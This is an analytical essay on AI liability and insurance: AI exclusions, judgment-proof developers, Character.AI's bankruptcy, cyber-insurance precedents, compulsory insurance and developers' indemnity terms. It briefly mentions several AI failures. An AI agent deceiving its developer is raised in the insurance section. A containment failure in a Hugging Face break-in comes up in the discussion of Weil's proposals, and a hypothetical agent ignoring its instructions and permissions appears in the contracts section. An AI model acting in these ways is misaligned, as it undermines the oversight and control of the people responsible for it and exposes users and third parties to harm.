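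Insurance brokers have objected to AI exclusions. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs the insurance brokerage at Marsh, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and lead to more disputes. He said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed such exclusions. Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping policies broad, but its threat matters because it is the world's largest insurance broker. Studer also accepted that AI agents create new exposures that insurers, brokers and clients will need to work out together.

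Specialist policies do not always fill the gap. Bloomberg Law reports that some cover only a named model used for a stated purpose. A developer that replaces its models every few months could easily end up with models that aren't covered. Bloomberg Law also reports that other policies exclude systems whose behavior the policyholder can't explain. That might exclude every frontier model, since nobody can fully explain how they work.

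### Whether AI will follow cyber insurance

People in the industry often compare AI with cyber risk. Insurers began selling cyber policies in the late 1990s, with narrow terms and low limits. Over the next two decades, standard general liability forms excluded more and more digital losses, while specialist insurers sold separate cyber policies. Insurers got better evidence about costs from large data breaches at Target, Sony Pictures, Anthem and Equifax between 2013 and 2017. By the late 2010s, US companies were paying several billion dollars a year for cyber cover.

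Cyber insurance also had an equivalent of silent AI cover. In June 2017 NotPetya, malware that the US and British governments blamed on Russia, spread through companies around the world. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, which did not mention such an attack. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war, but New Jersey courts sided with Merck. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, began requiring property policies to state whether they covered cyber losses.

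Some evidence suggests that AI is on the same path, only faster. Between January 2025 and January 2026, professional liability insurers went from not mentioning AI to either explicitly covering it or excluding it, according to research by the broker Willis reported in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. In June 2026, CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products. On this view, exclusions are a useful first step, because an insurer can't charge properly for AI risk while it goes unnoticed in other policies.

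Businesses could buy separate cyber cover when standard policies began to exclude cyber risks, but Rosanes reports that contractors who lose AI cover today have no replacement policy from an admitted insurer, meaning one that state regulators license and whose policy forms they oversee. That may soon change, since Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched an AI liability policy for small businesses in March 2026.

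The process also took too long to be a useful model. CSIS points out that if AI insurance also takes 20 years, it will arrive in 2046, long after businesses have decided how to use the technology. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that the usual approach of starting small and expanding as claims data accumulate may never work, because the data go out of date so quickly. It still predicts that policies with limits in the billions will be possible by 2030 if insurers share incident data, testing and standards. Many of its contributors work for insurers or brokers that would gain from such a market, and competing insurers may be reluctant to share what they know.

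RAND, a US research organization, is concerned about a growing mismatch between the rapid adoption of AI by businesses and the fragmented insurance for it. It also warns that disputes could arise over what is covered. Cyber insurance had similar disputes, including one involving Merck, but the market still grew. The disputes may even have helped by forcing insurers to write clearer policies.

CSIS thinks correlated losses are the most important difference between cyber and AI risk. It argues that a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others that use the same software, while a defect in an AI model could affect thousands of deployers at once. This understates how correlated cyber losses can be, since NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update each hit many companies at once. The difference still matters because so many businesses depend on the same few models.

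Insurers will probably deal with this by excluding shared failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers exclude losses caused by an upstream model provider's failure, at least for now. Deployers could then have a working insurance market for ordinary errors, such as a chatbot promising the wrong refund, much as businesses came to have for data breaches. Frontier developers would gain much less, because insurers would exclude their largest losses. In the late 2010s, a $10 billion judgment against one developer would have exceeded a full year of US cyber premiums.

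## How keeping or transferring a risk changes safety effort

The argument that companies should keep their core business risks depends on their paying for accidents, because whoever pays for an accident has a good reason to prevent it. But a developer that can't insure a loss keeps only as much of it as it can pay. If a disaster costs far more than the developer has, most of the cost falls on the victims, who never agreed to take it.

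### The judgment-proof model

Steven Shavell worked out what this does to safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In his model, a company decides how much to spend on care, x. The yearly probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. The accident would cause a loss L, and the company has assets A. The company chooses the x that makes this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x) × min(A, L)

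The term min(A, L) is the smaller of the company's assets and the loss. Society's cost is x + p(x) × L, which equals the company's cost if the company can pay for the whole loss. If it can't, it ignores part of the harm when it decides how careful to be.

Suppose an AI developer has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. For $300 million a year, it could test its most capable models in a much more secure environment, which would cut the chance to 1 percent. This would reduce the expected harm by 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year, so the precaution is worth more than three times its cost. Whether the developer pays for it depends on its assets and its insurance:

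| Developer's position | What the precaution saves the developer each year | Does it spend the $300 million? |
|---|---|---|
| It has over $100 billion and no insurance | $1 billion | Yes |
| It has $20 billion and no insurance | $200 million | No |
| An insurer covers the whole loss for a flat premium | Nothing | No |
| An insurer covers the whole loss and charges less if the developer takes the precaution | $1 billion | Yes |

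The developer with $20 billion can lose only that much, so the precaution reduces its expected losses by 1 percent of $20 billion, or $200 million, which is less than the $300 million cost. It would need $30 billion in assets to break even. The developer with a flat premium pays the same amount whether or not it takes the precaution. If the premium is fair and reflects the precaution, it is $2 billion a year without the precaution and $1 billion with it, so the developer gains by spending the $300 million.

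But a developer with $20 billion has no reason to buy that policy. The policy and the precaution together would cost it $1.3 billion a year, while going without both would cost it an average of $400 million. This is why proposals to solve the problem with insurance usually make it compulsory.

Once a loss exceeds a company's assets, its size no longer matters to the company financially. A developer with $20 billion in assets would lose no more in a $1 trillion disaster than in a $100 billion one, and it would gain nothing from a precaution that cut the damage from $100 billion to $40 billion. An essay in Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. This would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the harm could be even greater.

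### What the simple model leaves out

The example assumes that the developer is liable whenever the disaster happens, but under negligence it is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would treat the secure test environment as reasonable care, a developer that pays for it is not liable. The developer with $20 billion would then spend the $300 million, because doing so saves it the full $400 million of expected damages. A developer needs only $15 billion for the precaution to be worth buying, half as much as before. However, the court has to know about the precaution and be able to check whether the developer took it, and care is often hard to prove. The victims of any disaster that still happened would get nothing from the developer.

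Limited assets can also make care slightly cheaper, as T. Randolph Beard showed in 1990. If the disaster bankrupts the developer, the $300 million it spent on the precaution would have gone to the victims anyway. With a 1 percent chance of disaster, this lowers the developer's expected cost of the precaution by only $3 million. Trout notes that Shavell found this effect matters less the rarer the accident, so it does little to prevent catastrophes.

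A company's assets also include the money it could raise after an accident. A developer with $20 billion in the bank and shares worth $200 billion might be able to sell enough new shares to pay a $100 billion judgment. If so, it has almost as much reason to be careful as a company with $100 billion in cash. But investors would have to be willing to buy those shares just after the company had caused a disaster, when governments might be about to restrict its products.

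Trout thinks competition affects frontier AI developers' safety effort more than limited assets do. He expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He argues that leaders who believe the winner of the AI race will shape humanity's future are unlikely to slow down over a fine. Competition encourages developers to fix everyday errors, since customers prefer a model that makes fewer mistakes, but it gives them little reason to prevent rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people.

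### Whether the largest developers could pay

Trout considered whether a $20 billion liability would bankrupt AI developers. He chose that figure because it is about the most that private insurers would cover, even for a company that holds several of the largest policies. In mid-2025 he found it very implausible that a liability of that size would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many startups probably couldn't have paid it. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors.

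Trout put Anthropic's yearly revenue at about $2 billion, but the company has since grown to $35 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, according to thezvi. In June 2026 it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than six times Trout's threshold. On paper, it could have paid for the whole $100 billion disaster in the example, so it would have had a good reason to take the precaution.

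Victims might not be able to collect that much, because Anthropic has promised a lot of money to other companies, including $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon for cloud services. thezvi puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and notes that its bonds are rated one notch below investment grade. If a company like this went bankrupt, it could cancel contracts, but the suppliers could then claim compensation. Accident victims generally rank alongside those suppliers and behind lenders who hold collateral.

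Suppose a developer goes bankrupt with $130 billion, owing $100 billion to victims and $300 billion to suppliers. If all the claims rank equally, the victims get a quarter of the money, or $32.5 billion. In an ordinary year, the suppliers could probably reduce their claims by renting their computers to someone else, but they might find few customers after a disaster that frightened people away from AI. Even a developer with a lot of cash could therefore be partly judgment-proof after such a disaster.

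A rich company can also protect its assets from a risk by leaving the risky work to a smaller company. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) found that small firms had become more common in industries that exposed workers to long-term health hazards, as one would expect if larger firms were avoiding liability. A developer could similarly put a dangerous project in a subsidiary with little money. Courts sometimes make a parent company pay its subsidiary's liabilities, but the subsidiary's lack of funds is generally not enough reason to do so.

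### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to artificial characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it had stopped developing its own foundation models and was adapting open-weight ones to save money. It was therefore no longer close to being a frontier developer, but it faced the sort of claims that worry frontier developers. Families had sued it over suicides and psychological harm, and several states were investigating or suing it.

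In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of the families' suits. Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings contained no admission of liability. Google was involved because it had licensed the startup's technology and rehired its founders. Five settlements were neither final nor paid when Character.AI went bankrupt, according to F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German report that relies on Reuters. A bankruptcy can pause lawsuits against the company while the court handles all claims together, but it doesn't automatically end claims against other defendants, so the families may still be able to collect from Google.

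Character.AI estimated its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. It hopes to settle all the claims together, including those by states and foreign regulators. By early December it had agreed to sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash and to license technology to Disney for $20 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The $44.7 million total is less than the low estimate of its liabilities, and the costs of the bankruptcy normally come out first. The families still don't know what they will receive. On December 3, state attorneys general who oppose the sales asked the judge to delay the approval hearing by a week, according to Geoghegan (2026), *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*.

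Much of the company's value had already left with its staff. Disney hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and expects to pay them $180 million over three years, nine times its offer for the license, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. None of that money goes to the company's creditors. Trout had warned about this in 2025, noting that AI startups' assets are mostly ideas and people, and that employees in California can leave for a competitor because noncompete clauses are void there. Disney and the former employees also negotiated releases from legal claims. The judge did not approve those releases but may consider them later.

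The lawsuits were only part of the reason for Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, and its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether the company took less care because it had little to lose. It is better evidence that people harmed by a small AI company may have to wait behind other creditors for a share of its few remaining assets, unless a richer defendant is also liable.

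### Whether insurers make companies safer

If an insurer has to pay for accidents, it has a reason to prevent them, even when its policyholder doesn't. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers therefore do much of what a regulator does. Insurers estimate harm, decide which safety measures are worth the cost, and monitor their policyholders. They can also write safety codes, refuse to cover careless policyholders, and decline claims from those who broke the policy's terms.

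Insurers can also pay for research that nobody else would fund. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects its neighbors. The owner has no reason to count that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. Similarly, one AI developer's safety research helps its rivals, and an accident at one company could damage all of them. Trout compares such an accident to the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, which hurt the whole nuclear industry.

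Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more skeptical that insurers improve safety in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Critics like them cite insurers that failed to cooperate on safety, charged too little in order to gain market share, or encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. An insurer can make money without making anyone safer, provided its premiums cover its claims. If it pays for safety research, competing insurers may use the results for free.

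Both sides agree that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but they dispute how often and under what conditions. Trout argues that insurers can reduce harm only if something was already making companies careless and the insurers' efforts outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. He thinks insurers can do little more to prevent everyday AI mistakes, because customers already punish companies for those. He sees much more potential for insurers to help prevent catastrophes that hurt third parties.

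His best evidence that insurers can handle rare disasters comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report put it at once in 20,000 years. The insurers were roughly right. But reactor designs changed slowly, whereas an insurer covering a frontier developer would have to revise its estimate every time the developer trained a more capable model.

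### The evidence from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest test of whether insurers improve the safety of complicated software. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped insurers would work out which security measures prevented attacks and give discounts to companies that used them, much as fire insurers encourage people to install sprinklers.

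*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurance mostly did not improve companies' security. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which asked whether a company used encryption but couldn't establish whether it did so properly. Most set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned no discount. Attackers also kept changing their methods. A sudden rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who then raised prices sharply.

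Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to follow the same pattern, because AI systems are at least as hard to assess as ordinary computer networks. The developer in the example would then pay a flat premium, and the $300 million precaution would save it nothing.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses and have agreed on some measures that clients must take, such as asking staff for a second proof of identity when they log in. He also argues that crude premiums have some value. If premiums rise with the scale of a company's AI deployment, the company pays more when it does more of something risky. This can discourage a developer from releasing a product that earns less than the extra premium, but it doesn't reward careful testing.

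Neither account establishes whether cyber insurance has reduced the number of successful attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff show that insurers didn't reward good security, but this doesn't prove that clients' security stayed the same. Trout shows that insurers now demand certain measures, but companies might have adopted them anyway as attacks became more common.

The two accounts also differ on how an insurer can influence a client. An insurer that can't calculate the right discount can still refuse to cover a company that lacks an essential safeguard. If insurance is compulsory, the developer in the example would then have to spend the $300 million or stop operating. This works well when insurers know which safeguards matter, as they do with login security, but they don't agree on how to prevent an AI agent from deceiving its developer.

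Insurers can also make it harder to learn from accidents. Some have provided lawyers who stopped forensic investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, because plaintiffs could use the findings to prove negligence. Trout suggests requiring companies to disclose more and removing the need to prove negligence in certain catastrophes, so that insurers gain less by hiding evidence.

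In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude instead that governments should require tests, audits and incident reports without waiting for insurers. California has started to do some of this. Its 2025 law S.B. 53 makes large developers report their risks and safeguards, but they note that it limits financial penalties to $1 million. A fine of that size would hardly persuade a developer to spend $300 million on a precaution, although public criticism of a bad report might.

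### Texas oil and gas wells

Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) provides unusually direct evidence on what happens when companies can no longer escape liability through bankruptcy. An oil or gas well can contaminate groundwater if its owner doesn't seal it properly after use. Many Texas producers were small firms that could go bankrupt and leave the state to pay.

In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to buy a bond, whose seller promises to pay cleanup costs up to a limit if the producer doesn't. Before that, many producers could pay a small fee instead. Bonds covering all of a producer's wells ranged from $25,000 to $250,000, depending on the number of wells. Because bond sellers can charge risky producers more or turn them down, the rule gave producers a reason to show that they were safe.

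The rule applied to each firm when its yearly operating license came up for renewal, so Boomhower could compare firms that had already met the requirement with similar firms that renewed later in the year. This helps separate the effect of the rule from the effect of changes in oil prices, which affected all the firms at once.

About 6 percent of producers left the market immediately. Most were small, and they were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among the firms that stayed, the smallest 80 percent cut their oil production by about 4 percent on average. Environmental results, including for groundwater, also improved sharply.

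The study is strong evidence that limited assets make firms less careful and that a fairly simple rule can help. However, some of the improvement came from bad firms leaving rather than from the others taking more care. That may be a good result in an industry with thousands of producers, but frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, and excluding one or two could seriously reduce competition.

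The Texas bonds also covered familiar, modest costs. Bond sellers could reasonably estimate the likely bill from a producer's wells and finances, without having to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened. The largest of these bonds was $250,000, compared with the $100 billion loss in the example.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes that governments require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. It responds to plans for licensed private auditors that developers would choose and pay. Weil, a law professor, argues that such auditors would have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. By contrast, an insurer that is too lenient has to pay claims.

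Policies would cover the developer as a whole rather than a particular model. The insurer would base the price on what it can observe beforehand, such as how much computing power the developer uses for training, how its models perform in safety tests, and how widely it deploys them. A major change, such as letting anyone download a model, would require a new assessment. Developers whose systems are hard to evaluate would pay more, which would give them a reason to be more open.

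Trout thinks insurers could cover $20 billion, which could change the developer's decision in the example. Suppose the developer with $20 billion has to buy that much cover, so that $40 billion is available to pay victims. The precaution then saves the insurer and the developer an expected $200 million a year each. If the insurer passes on its saving through a lower premium, the developer saves $400 million and spends the $300 million on the precaution. With a flat premium, the developer saves only $200 million and doesn't take the precaution. In both cases, $60 billion of the harm would go unpaid.

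The developer's incentive to prevent accidents also depends on whether it or its insurer pays first. Trout notes that Weil would prefer the insurance to start only after the developer has used up its own assets. If the insurer paid first, a $15 billion accident would cost the developer nothing apart from higher premiums later. If the developer paid first, it would lose the $15 billion itself, so it would still have a strong reason to prevent the accident. But it would be paying for insurance that mainly benefits victims and doesn't protect its research budget or keep it out of bankruptcy.

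A government could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. If the developer in the example had to hold at least $30 billion, the precaution would pay for itself, and no insurer would need to judge how safe the developer was. But the rule would exclude a careful company with only $10 billion, while compulsory insurance might let it operate at a reasonable premium. The required assets would also have to be set aside for victims, or other creditors could take them.

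Economists disagree about whether asset requirements or insurance requirements are better. Trout cites theoretical work suggesting that asset requirements may be better when companies mainly control the chance of an accident, and insurance may be better when they mainly control its size. If a precaution cut the damage from $100 billion to $40 billion, a developer with $30 billion would still lose everything, but an insurer that covered the whole loss would save $60 billion. An insurer with a $20 billion limit would pay $20 billion either way, so this advantage of insurance disappears for the largest disasters.

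Weil accepts that limit. An insurer facing a loss far beyond its capital is judgment-proof too, so it has no more reason than a paid auditor to think carefully about extreme risks. He would require insurers to publish their assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. He also argues that stronger containment and closer monitoring of AI agents would reduce both insurable accidents and catastrophes. This seems right for the break-in at Hugging Face, where containment failed. It seems less true of precautions that help only against a rare danger, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

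### Captives and self-insurance

Google and Microsoft already use captive insurers to cover their own risks, according to Trout, who expects major AI companies to do the same if insurers exclude catastrophic AI losses. OpenAI had about $60 billion from investors when it was considering paying claims from those funds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

A captive can buy reinsurance, organize claims handling and set money aside before an accident, and its regulator may require it to hold reserves. But if a developer with $20 billion moves $5 billion into a captive that has no reinsurance, the group still has $20 billion, so the $300 million precaution still saves it only $200 million.

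The effect on safety therefore depends mostly on the parent's wealth. In the example, a company with over $100 billion that insures itself bears the whole loss, so it takes the precaution. A company this rich could take more care when it insures itself than when it pays a flat premium to an insurer that can't tell whether it is careful, because the flat premium creates moral hazard.

Trout objects that a captive insurer belongs to the company it is supposed to check. It is unlikely to refuse cover when its parent is about to release a dangerous model, and it has no reason to fund safety research that would help the parent's rivals. He would not let developers meet a legal insurance requirement with a captive that covers only its owner. He prefers a mutual, an insurer that several developers own together, because no single member could control it.

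The objection is strongest if a developer misjudges its own risk. A captive that bases its premiums on the parent's estimates will repeat the parent's mistakes. A developer can partly fix this by having its captive buy reinsurance for some of the loss, because a reinsurer with its own money at stake has a reason to question those estimates. Even a developer that could easily afford the loss may therefore benefit from buying some outside cover.

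### Punitive damages for near misses

Some catastrophes would cause more harm than any company or insurer could pay for, so Weil separately proposes that courts act on near misses, which are smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. The developer would pay for the damage it caused, plus punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe it risked.

In the example, the developer has $20 billion, so it ignores the other $80 billion of a $100 billion loss. Suppose near misses happen ten times as often as catastrophes, and the precaution halves the chance of both. A court can make up for the missing $80 billion by charging the developer a tenth of it, or $8 billion, for each near miss. The precaution cuts the yearly chance of a near miss from 20 percent to 10 percent, which saves the developer an expected $800 million. It also saves the developer an expected $200 million on catastrophes,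 for a total of $1 billion, the full reduction in expected harm. The developer then takes the precaution without insurance.

The calculation works only if near misses are common enough. If they were just twice as common as catastrophes, the right award would be $40 billion, and the developer couldn't pay that either. With $20 billion in assets, it could pay the award only if there were at least four near misses for every catastrophe. Some disasters, such as the misuse of a model to design a weapon, might come with hardly any near misses.

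A jury considering the Hugging Face break-in would also have to estimate how often such an incident leads to a catastrophe, even though no AI catastrophe of this sort has happened. If it guessed 1 in 100 when the true rate was 1 in 10, the award would be ten times too small. If it guessed too high, the award could bankrupt a developer over a minor accident.

US constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be acceptable. For a near miss that caused $10 million of damage, nine times the damage is $90 million, about 1 percent of the $8 billion in the example. Weil's supporters could point to *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have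 done much more harm. But that potential harm was much easier to estimate than the harm from an AI catastrophe.

The proposal could also discourage developers from looking for near misses, much as premiums based on reported incidents would, because each discovery could cost $8 billion. Courts could charge developers less for incidents they report and much more for those they hide, but a large discount would weaken their incentive to prevent incidents.

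A developer based in California or New York would probably have to pay punitive damages itself, because those states bar insurance for them. That helps if the aim is to make developers more careful. Insurers could still pay for the ordinary damage from a near miss, and they would have good reason to raise the premium afterward.

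## Indemnities and liability limits in contracts

A developer can also transfer losses without an insurer, through its contracts with customers. A business that uses a frontier model either accepts the developer's standard terms or negotiates its own, and those terms largely decide which of the two companies pays when something goes wrong. Three kinds of clause do most of the work:

- A **warranty** is a promise about the product. If the product falls short, the seller owes the buyer a remedy, such as a repair, a refund or damages.
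- A **limitation of liability** caps what one party can recover from the other, or rules out some kinds of loss entirely.
- An **indemnity**, a promise to cover another party's losses or claims, often includes a duty to defend, which means hiring the lawyers and running the case.

An indemnity resembles insurance, but a developer doesn't pool unrelated risks as an insurer does, and the event that triggers its indemnities may hurt the developer too. Suppose a court rules that a model's answers infringe copyright, and publishers then sue 10,000 of the developer's business customers for $200,000 each. If the publishers win, the developer would owe $2 billion when it may also have to withdraw the model and pay damages of its own. Indemnities that customers give developers are often weaker still, since a small customer's indemnity is worth no more than the customer's assets.

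### Copyright cover for business customers

By the end of 2023, Anthropic had joined Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others in protecting customers against intellectual property claims over model outputs, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Users of free versions generally got no such protection.

Developers' cover for intellectual property claims is now fairly broad. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic defends paying customers against claims that its training data or its models' outputs violate someone's intellectual property, and pays any judgment. Google Cloud also promises to cover claims over both. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, cover claims over outputs for ChatGPT Enterprise customers and for companies that build on its models. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement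 also covers claims that the service itself infringes. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic caps what it would pay under these promises.

The exclusions matter as much as the promise. OpenAI doesn't pay if the customer:

- knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe;
- switched off or ignored the safety features or citations that OpenAI provides;
- changed the output, or used it with products from other companies;
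- had no right to use the material it fed into the model;
- faces a trademark claim over its use of the output in trade;
- got the infringing content from a third party's service.

The third exclusion could remove a lot of the cover, because most businesses edit what a model writes or put it into other software. Anthropic's similar exclusion applies only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the change or combination. If an advertising agency adds its client's logo to a generated paragraph that copies a novel, the copying has nothing to do with the logo, so Anthropic should still pay. Under its own wording, OpenAI could argue that any change ends the cover. Anthropic also excludes patented inventions that appear in an output, so it would not cover a drug company that makes a molecule suggested by Claude if a rival holds the patent.

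Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, sets conditions on its copyright protection for customers, much as an insurer would. Its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires Azure customers to give the model a standing instruction not to infringe copyright and to test their application for copied material. Those who generate text or code must also turn on certain filters. A customer that wants Microsoft to defend it must show that it met every requirement and hand over its test report, so one that ran the tests but lost the report might lose its protection.

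Indemnities often exclude new products. OpenAI excludes beta services and a tool that creates synthetic voices from written prompts. Google Cloud covers only the products it lists, and it covers only generally available versions for developers who call its models directly. Google also covers only use that the customer pays for, and stops covering an output if the customer keeps using it after the rightsholder complains, according to Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

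### Damage caps and promises by customers

For most losses other than copyright claims, the customer can recover very little. OpenAI and Anthropic both cap their total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, found that OpenAI's exclusion was still in place in August 2026. OpenAI's cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's standard terms have no such exception, but California law governs them for most customers and voids clauses that excuse a company's own fraud or wilful injury.

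The warranties are also limited. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, and otherwise provides them "as is." Anthropic disclaims any promise that outputs are accurate or error-free.

Consumers face lower caps. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), a user can recover at most the larger of $100 and what they paid in the past 12 months. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) use six months instead. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover up to $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. But both companies limit their liability only as far as the law allows, and US courts generally don't let a seller's terms block a product liability claim for physical injury. These caps are unlikely to protect a developer from a claim like the Wan family's if the court treats the chatbot as a product.

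Customers also indemnify developers. A business that uses OpenAI's models must cover third-party claims over the applications it builds, its inputs and outputs, and any use that breaks the agreement. The 12-month cap does not apply to these indemnities. Anthropic requires less of business customers, who mainly cover claims related to their inputs and to uses that break its rules. Its consumer terms are broader and require individual users to indemnify it for claims arising from their use of the service. Google Cloud customers must defend Google if a third party sues over their data or applications, according to ConductAtlas.

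Microsoft has the most striking clause, which covers "High-Risk Use," meaning any use in which a failure of the service could kill or seriously injure someone or damage property or the environment. The customer must pay all damages and legal costs from such a use, without a cap, even if the claim is that Microsoft was negligent. If a hospital connected an Azure model to its drug pumps and a mistake by Microsoft killed a patient, the hospital would have to reimburse Microsoft for the resulting damages and legal costs, to the extent that a court enforced the clause.

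Developers have recently extended this approach to agents. According to ConductAtlas, on September 30, 2026, OpenAI added responsibilities for people who use its autonomous agents, called dots. OpenAI makes users responsible for what the agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and for supervising them in proportion to the possible consequences. Anthropic makes consumers responsible for all actions that Claude takes for them, and Microsoft makes customers responsible for the agents they build.

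### Whether the better-informed party bears the risk

Risk therefore moves in both directions, as the table shows.

| | The developer takes on | The customer takes on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Claims that its service or outputs infringe | Claims over the customer's applications and content |
| Anthropic | Claims over training data and outputs | Claims over inputs and forbidden uses |
| Google Cloud | Claims over training data and outputs | Claims over the customer's data and applications |
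| Microsoft | Claims over outputs, if the customer used the safeguards | Claims from any high-risk use |

At first sight, this follows Schrand and Unal's theory that each risk should go to the party that understands it better. The developer knows what it used for training and can test how often a model repeats it, while a customer can hardly tell whether a paragraph came from a novel. Most of the exclusions also fit the theory, since only the customer knows whether it had the right to upload a document or what it plans to print on its packaging.

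It also makes sense for customers to bear losses from use, because the developer may not know whether a customer is using its model to write a birthday poem or control a chemical plant. An English court dealt with a similar problem in *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken shaft to the makers, who needed it as a pattern for a new one, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to award the lost profits because the carrier hadn't known that the delay would stop the mill. Rules like this encourage customers with a lot at stake to say so, and to pay for extra care.

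Liability no longer matches information when the model itself fails. Suppose a customer gives an agent clear instructions and sensible permissions, and the agent ignores them. The developer knows far more about how often that happens, and only the developer can retrain the model, yet the customer bears nearly all of the loss. If contracts assigned losses to the party with better information, developers would cover some of these failures too.

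Other reasons probably explain the copyright promises better. Corporate lawyers were worried about copyright when they first considered these products, and once one supplier offered an indemnity, its rivals had to follow. An indemnity also gives the developer control of the lawsuit. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to choose the lawyers and run the defense. This matters because a customer with little at stake might settle cheaply or argue badly, and a lost case could become a precedent against the developer's whole business.

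Making customers bear the losses from model failures can also weaken a developer's incentive to improve safety. Suppose a $1 million fix would save 1,000 deployers an expected $5,000 a year each, or $5 million in total. If liability caps leave the developer with only 2 percent of the losses, the fix saves it $100,000 a year, so it has no direct reason to act. Customers could solve this by each paying $1,000 a year more for the safer model, but only if they could tell it was safer.

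### Weil and Arnold's case for freedom of contract

That condition matters to an argument by Weil and Arnold (2025) in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state-commissioned plan for regulating frontier AI. They want liability to play a larger part in AI policy. A common objection is that this would produce too many lawsuits, and they answer that developers, users and the companies in between should have wide freedom to waive liability or divide it by contract.

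They reason that companies with good information will give each risk to whoever can reduce it most cheaply. So they support rules that make developers disclose more and let outsiders evaluate their models, since customers could then bargain with better information. They don't think such rules should replace liability. A developer that escaped lawsuits by publishing reports would lose its reason to take any precaution the rules didn't mention.

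A small deployer accepts standard terms with one click and has no failure rates to compare, so a cap in its contract is weak evidence that the cap is efficient. Large customers are better placed because they can negotiate terms and test models themselves. The spread of copyright indemnities in 2023 shows that competition can improve standard terms when customers know what to ask for.

Weil and Arnold make one exception, for third-party harm, because a victim such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has no contract to bargain over.

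Two companies can respect the pedestrian's right to sue both of them and still agree that the deployer will reimburse the developer, as Microsoft's clause on high-risk uses provides. This doesn't harm the pedestrian if both companies can pay. But it gives the developer less reason to prevent the accident, and the deployer may be unable to fix the model. Weil and Arnold approve of indemnities in general but don't discuss this use of them. A rule that let developers shift the cost of third-party harm only for causes the deployer controls, such as bad instructions or missing supervision, would fit their reasoning better than a clause that also covers the developer's own negligence.

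### Victims who did not sign

An indemnity also fails to protect the developer when the company that gave it cannot pay. Suppose a deployer's agent causes an accident in California, and a jury awards the victim $10 million for medical bills and lost earnings and $5 million for pain and suffering. The jury finds the deployer 80 percent at fault and the developer 20 percent. In a negligence case, California lets a victim collect all the financial losses from any defendant at fault, but only that defendant's share of the award for pain and suffering.

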